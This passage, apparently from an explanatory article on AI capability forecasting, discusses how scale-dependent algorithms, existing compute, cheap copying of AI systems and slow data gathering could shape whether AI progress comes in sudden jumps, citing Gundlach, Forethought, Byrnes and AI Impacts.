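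Existing hardware could also make the gains from a new insight arrive faster than the transformer's did. When transformers appeared, nobody had enough computing power to get a 352-fold gain from them. If a new learner depended on scale in the same way, enormous data centres and vast collections of text and video would already be available to train it. Its discoverers might see little improvement in small experiments and then get several years' worth of gains from the first large training run. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation of this kind can even reduce performance at small scale, so researchers could overlook it for years.

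Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such innovations as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones. It says they could form part of a plausible argument for or against a software-only explosion in AI capability, depending on one's other assumptions. A shortage of chips or power would slow progress if it needs ever larger machines, but if those machines already exist, developers can apply a new insight at once.

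Cheap copies would amplify a jump in a similar way. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs soon after someone learns to make one. The number of years of efficiency gained does not include this increase in workers. In response to the general argument from copying, AI Impacts says that software always spreads cheaply, and that each new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse. On that view, copying can magnify a discontinuity but cannot create one. This does not rebut Byrnes's argument, because he expects the discontinuity to come from the learner itself.

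Data is less flexible than hardware. A better learner could extract more from existing text, but a competent agent also needs knowledge of the particular world it acts in, and some of that knowledge has never been recorded. Gathering it can be slow. A drug trial, for example, takes as long as the patients take to respond. A small core could therefore bring a sudden jump in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check results within seconds, but a much slower rise in work that depends on slow physical processes.
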